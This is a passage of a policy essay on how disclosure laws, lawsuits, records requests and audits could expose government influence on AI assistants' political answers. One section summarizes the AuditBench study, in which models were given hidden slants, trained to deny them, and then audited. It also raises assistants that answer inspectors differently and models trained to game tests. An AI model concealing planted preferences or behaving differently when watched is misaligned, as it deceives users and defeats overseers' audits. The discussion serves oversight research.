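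## What would disclosure reveal, and what would it miss?

Most of the evidence about what causes a slant is inside companies and government offices. Outsiders see it only if someone publishes it or a law or lawsuit forces its release. Researchers who study the film program can read the Pentagon's own notes, but the documents available on AI are more scattered and expose different kinds of influence.

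| Disclosure | Influence it could expose | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification and its past editions | A new rule about a political subject | A new way of applying an old rule |
| System prompt | A quick instruction to favor or avoid something | Slant from training, or from a filter |
| Training-data summary | Heavy use of state media websites | Copies of state news on other websites |
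| Bias test results | A lopsided pattern of answers | Topics outside the test |
| Dated model versions | Roughly when the answers changed | The reason for the change |
| Government contracts | Written terms about a model's answers | Informal requests, and companies with no contract |
| Log of government requests | Which official asked for what, and when | Unrecorded requests and anticipatory compliance |

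Only contracts and request logs would directly show that an official wanted something. The other documents only describe the product.

### Published rules and prompts

OpenAI keeps dated editions of its Model Spec online. The February 2025 edition, published a few weeks after President Trump took office, put new emphasis on intellectual freedom and on discussing controversial subjects. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that it was not trying to appease the new administration and had long believed in giving users more control. Readers can compare the editions to see what changed and when, but they have only the company's word for why.

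Anthropic also publishes its constitution, but the document doesn't identify who has to approve changes to it, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Mowshowitz thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, which is reasonable for a document that is still developing. But unless outsiders know the approval procedure, they can't tell whether a particular edit followed it.

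Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must disclose something more specific. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, they must report the principles each of their most powerful models should follow, how the model should prioritize those principles, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and its system prompt. The list of refusal topics could be revealing if it included criticism of a particular government. However, companies send these reports to the EU's AI Office and must publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. GovAI also notes that the code leaves open how much detail a company must give. A company might list "political persuasion" but leave out the instructions its raters use to decide what counts as persuasion.

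Some companies publish system prompts voluntarily. Anthropic posts the main instructions for its Claude apps, and xAI began posting Grok's after the "white genocide" episode of May 2025. That July, journalists could see in the published prompts that xAI had added a line about "politically incorrect" claims and then removed it. Disclosure revealed these edits quickly, though it didn't show who had wanted the line. A company that expected such scrutiny could keep its published prompt bland and change the assistant's answers through a filter or post-training.

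### Summaries of training data

The most detailed disclosure laws cover training data, mainly to benefit copyright owners. The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help rightsholders learn what kinds of material a company used and how it collected them. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the official template also has a section for the top 10 percent of the domain names the company took content from. That list could help researchers who study propaganda, because it might include a state news agency's website.

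OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names none of these domains. In the template's space for them, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals." The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. OpenAI applies the same summary to every later release of the model, so readers may not be able to tell from it what changed in an update.

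The template makes it easy for companies to be vague in places. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the largest of which has no upper limit. Kieran Maynard compared the filings for 11 models and found six in the top range, including both Google's Gemini 3 Pro family and a small open model. The rule about domain names is also unclear. In *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that companies didn't know whether to calculate the 10 percent separately for text, images and other kinds of content. That uncertainty could lead a company to list fewer domains, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI listed none.

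Even with a complete list, a reader would miss most of the Chinese state news that Waight and colleagues found, because it was on websites whose names would not look suspicious.

Companies were also slow to publish training-data summaries. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries during that period. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before enforcement began. The Oversight Board had tested that model in March.

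*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, describes how hard the summaries were to find. The lab discovered some only by accident. Its fuller count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that appear to have none. The lab cites a news report that the AI Office is investigating. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines persuaded some companies to publish, but they didn't publish much.

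California has required a similar disclosure since January 2026. AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111*, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system available to Californians. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law requires developers to cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its purpose and whether the developer processed it. A developer must publish new documentation when it substantially changes a system, for example by fine-tuning it.

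The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs and names no dataset. A summary this general can stay accurate through almost any change to a model. OpenAI's summary dates the start of data collection to about 2018, while the European summary for GPT-6 Astra dates the start of web page collection to about March 2013. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so someone else presumably saved the earliest pages, but neither document explains the difference in dates.

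Another California AI disclosure law, SB 53, concerns catastrophic risks. It requires the biggest developers to publish safety plans and a report on each new frontier model, but they don't have to disclose how the model handles politics.

### Can a state demand more detail?

xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013. In a court filing quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company called it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that hands competitors a roadmap. xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok. California replies that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product, which help people compare systems and work out where their biases might come from.

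According to Lawfare, the dispute depends heavily on how strictly judges review the law. xAI wants the strictest test, under which California would need a compelling reason and a closely tailored rule. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, reasoning that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a victory for xAI could also invalidate other disclosure laws.

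The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, supports California. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can help people make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers.

xAI's warning about a roadmap is hard to accept for a document like OpenAI's California statement, which would teach a competitor almost nothing. But a summary detailed enough to expose political influence might list websites, filtering rules and the instructions for raters, and some of those could be real trade secrets. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. If legislators wanted to learn about government pressure in particular, they could avoid much of this problem by asking about contacts with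 officials instead of training methods.

### Test scores and old models

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily publish results from their own political bias tests. A company can look good in such a test by choosing easy questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that only about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for information that could help them decide, such as where candidates stood on an issue. A perfect score for refusing to endorse candidates would therefore reveal little about the answers most voters get.

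Access to old models would let outsiders test them with questions of their own choosing. OpenAI offers developers dated versions of many models but eventually retires them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't give researchers access. To recreate the answers that users got, a researcher would also need the system prompt, filters and search results from the same date, because the model is only part of the product.

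European regulators have a stronger right to examine models than the public does, because the Commission's enforcement powers include demanding access to them. In principle, regulators could compare two versions of a model that outsiders can no longer use.

### Can auditors find a hidden preference?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an auditor can discover a behavior that a developer has deliberately trained into a model. The researchers made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and then trained each version not to confess to it. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was skepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when a user brought up specific legislation.

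The auditor was an AI agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It was told that each model had a planted behavior, but not what the behavior was. At the end of each investigation it could make ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| Access the auditor had | Investigations that found the behavior |
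|---|---|
| Chat, including the power to write a system prompt | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many replies forced to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second AI model supplied a wide variety of prompts. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse overall than the best external tools. The honesty adjustment was harmful because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the auditor wasted time on false leads.

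A narrow political slant can easily escape notice. In one version of the model biased against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that described the model's internal activity in words, and in 15 with forced openings. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, which the auditor rarely discovered by chatting. A commercial assistant that answered inspectors differently from the public would pose a similar problem.

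Results also depended on how the researchers had hidden the behavior. For the most resistant models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real audits could be easier than these figures suggest, because newer models would probably be better investigators. They could also be harder, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a single behavior added by brief extra training may be easier to detect than one spread through a model's whole training.

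In a similar, earlier experiment at Anthropic, three of four teams of human auditors found a hidden objective in a model. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others could study its weights and training data. This is a reason to give auditors more access than ordinary customers have, although four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped.

Someone looking for government influence would have an advantage over these auditors, because the government's leaders and policies are the obvious subjects to check. But even an audit that found a preference for Russia's interests, for example, would not show whether the preference came from Russia, an employee or the training text.

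### Versions built for governments

Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, so a reader can't assume that it describes every version of Claude. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the document but was not speaking for the company, said in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that a constitution would ideally cover every model whose behavior people might care about, including those a company uses internally. He said that Anthropic's does not fully do so.

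Little is known publicly about the models that governments get instead of the public ones. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. It said these models refused less often when working with classified material and better understood intelligence and defense documents. Those differences suit the work and don't suggest a political slant. But the announcement didn't include a separate constitution that outsiders could compare with the public one.

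The disclosure rules have the same gap. AB 2013 exempts national security, military and defense systems that only a federal entity can use. The EU's AI Act excludes systems built exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the budget office's memo on unbiased AI does not bind national security systems. Secrecy makes sense for a model that helps plan operations, but it is harder to justify for an office assistant that summarizes news or drafts speeches. A slant in that assistant could influence officials, and it could be disclosed without revealing any military secret.

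Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so a report by the company might describe the model it delivered but not the instructions officials later added.

### Changes made for Washington

Federal buyers may ask a vendor about changes it made for foreign governments and about training done abroad, but the budget office's memo has no question about changes made for the US government. This omission is understandable in a buying guide, since an agency already knows what it has asked for. But it may not know what another department has requested from the same company, and the public knows less than either agency.

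Vendors' answers are also meant for the buyer. They could be fairly reliable, because companies could face liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). The final GSA clause also requires vendors to report changes that materially increase bias. Neither rule requires the agency to share what it learns.

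The other disclosure laws don't fill this gap. California's 12 topics and the European template both concern data. A filing might mention a legal requirement in general terms, as OpenAI does when it tells the EU that it screens out content illegal under European law. The Code of Practice could reveal a new refusal topic to European regulators, but it doesn't require companies to say who asked for the refusal.

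The FTC's proposed policy on secret steering might in theory apply to a company that slanted its answers to please the White House. But the policy is a weak safeguard, because the FTC would have to punish the company for doing what another part of the government wanted, and the president can influence both.

Companies' own reports on government requests mostly don't cover pressure to change how an assistant presents an issue. OpenAI and Anthropic have published how often officials demand users' data. Google has counted government requests to remove content since 2010, which is more relevant, but a removal request concerns a particular item, such as a video or search result. An official who wants an assistant to sound more positive about tariffs isn't asking the company to remove anything. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online services to count orders from national authorities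 about illegal content, but not informal requests about lawful opinions.

### What a records request can reach

The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, but not Congress, the president's closest advisers or the companies themselves. It therefore doesn't cover a senator's letter to Google unless an agency has a copy. State records laws may cover a letter from a state attorney general, but their terms vary.

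An agency can withhold a company's trade secrets and confidential business information. The Supreme Court broadened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), ruling that companies don't have to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. Information can qualify if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. System prompts, filter settings and unpublished test results could easily meet that standard. Agencies normally warn the company before releasing such material and let it object.

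Researchers have a better chance of getting the government's own terms, since an official's demand isn't a company's trade secret. But a separate law generally bars agencies from releasing a vendor's proposal in a competitive purchase unless the contract incorporates it. Public spending databases usually give a contract's value and a short description, but not its full text. A vendor's promise to adjust a model's answers might therefore stay secret even if the sale is public.

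Another exemption protects discussions within the government before it makes a decision. It could cover a memo in which officials debated whether to complain about a chatbot, but ordinarily not the complaint they then sent to the company, because the company is an outside party with its own interests. An official could avoid leaving a written complaint by telephoning instead. The law doesn't require agencies to record calls or to write an account of them when a researcher requests one. A calendar might show that a call took place, but not whether the official asked the company to change the chatbot's answer about the president.

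A lawsuit can reveal more. When Anthropic sued, the court described an email in which Emil Michael told Dario Amodei that they were "very close," so the public can now read it. Lawyers can also question witnesses about conversations that nobody wrote down. But someone has to be willing and able to sue, and a company that quietly gave in would have little reason to.

### A public log, and its problems

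The most direct remedy would be a public log of government requests to change an assistant's answers. Each entry could list the date, the government office, the product, the requested change, any law or contract the official cited, and what the company did. The log would include requests made in letters, phone calls, and meetings, whether they came from the U.S. government or a foreign one.

Some log entries would be dangerous to publish in full. An official might ask a company to stop its assistant from explaining a newly discovered way to make a weapon, and the text of the request could help someone build it. The log could at first list only the office that made the request and the general subject, and add the details later. Officials would then be tempted to label embarrassing requests as security matters, so an independent reviewer, such as an inspector general or a judge, would have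 to check what they held back.

A log would also cost money, especially for a small developer. A legislature could limit the requirement to assistants with many millions of users and to answers about politics, public policy and officials. Even then, employees would have to decide whether a remark at a conference counted as a request. A simple rule might require them to record any message from an official that identifies an answer or a topic and suggests a change. That would include messages such as a correction to the address of a polling place, but publishing those would do no harm.

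Evasion is a more serious problem. An official could hint instead of asking, or a company could record a demand as customer feedback. If officials and companies had to keep separate logs, a request that appeared in only one would look suspicious. Both sides could still agree to omit a request, but legal protection for employees who report such omissions would make that agreement riskier, because several people at a company usually have to know about a change before it reaches users.

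The duty to report would be easier to defend in court if it fell on officials rather than companies. A company could argue, as xAI does, that the state was forcing it to speak. Federal officials have no similar right to withhold their official requests if Congress requires disclosure, although the White House might resist on other grounds. But officials would then be keeping the record, and they have the most to hide.

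A less burdensome option would adapt the certificate that the Pentagon requires from film producers about Chinese demands. An AI company could certify each year whether it had changed its public assistant's answers at the request of any government, including its own. A false statement could expose the company to a consumer protection case. But readers would not know from a "yes" which subject the changes concerned, and a company that had changed answers in anticipation of a request could truthfully say "no".

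A log would also miss anticipatory compliance, so researchers would still need to compare versions of a company's models. Companies could let vetted researchers use retired models on request. Running old models takes computing power, and some lack newer protections against misuse, so supervised access would be safer than a public service. For unclassified government assistants, agencies could publish the assistants' answers to test questions. They would need to keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly, or a developer could train its model to do well on the test without changing its other answers.
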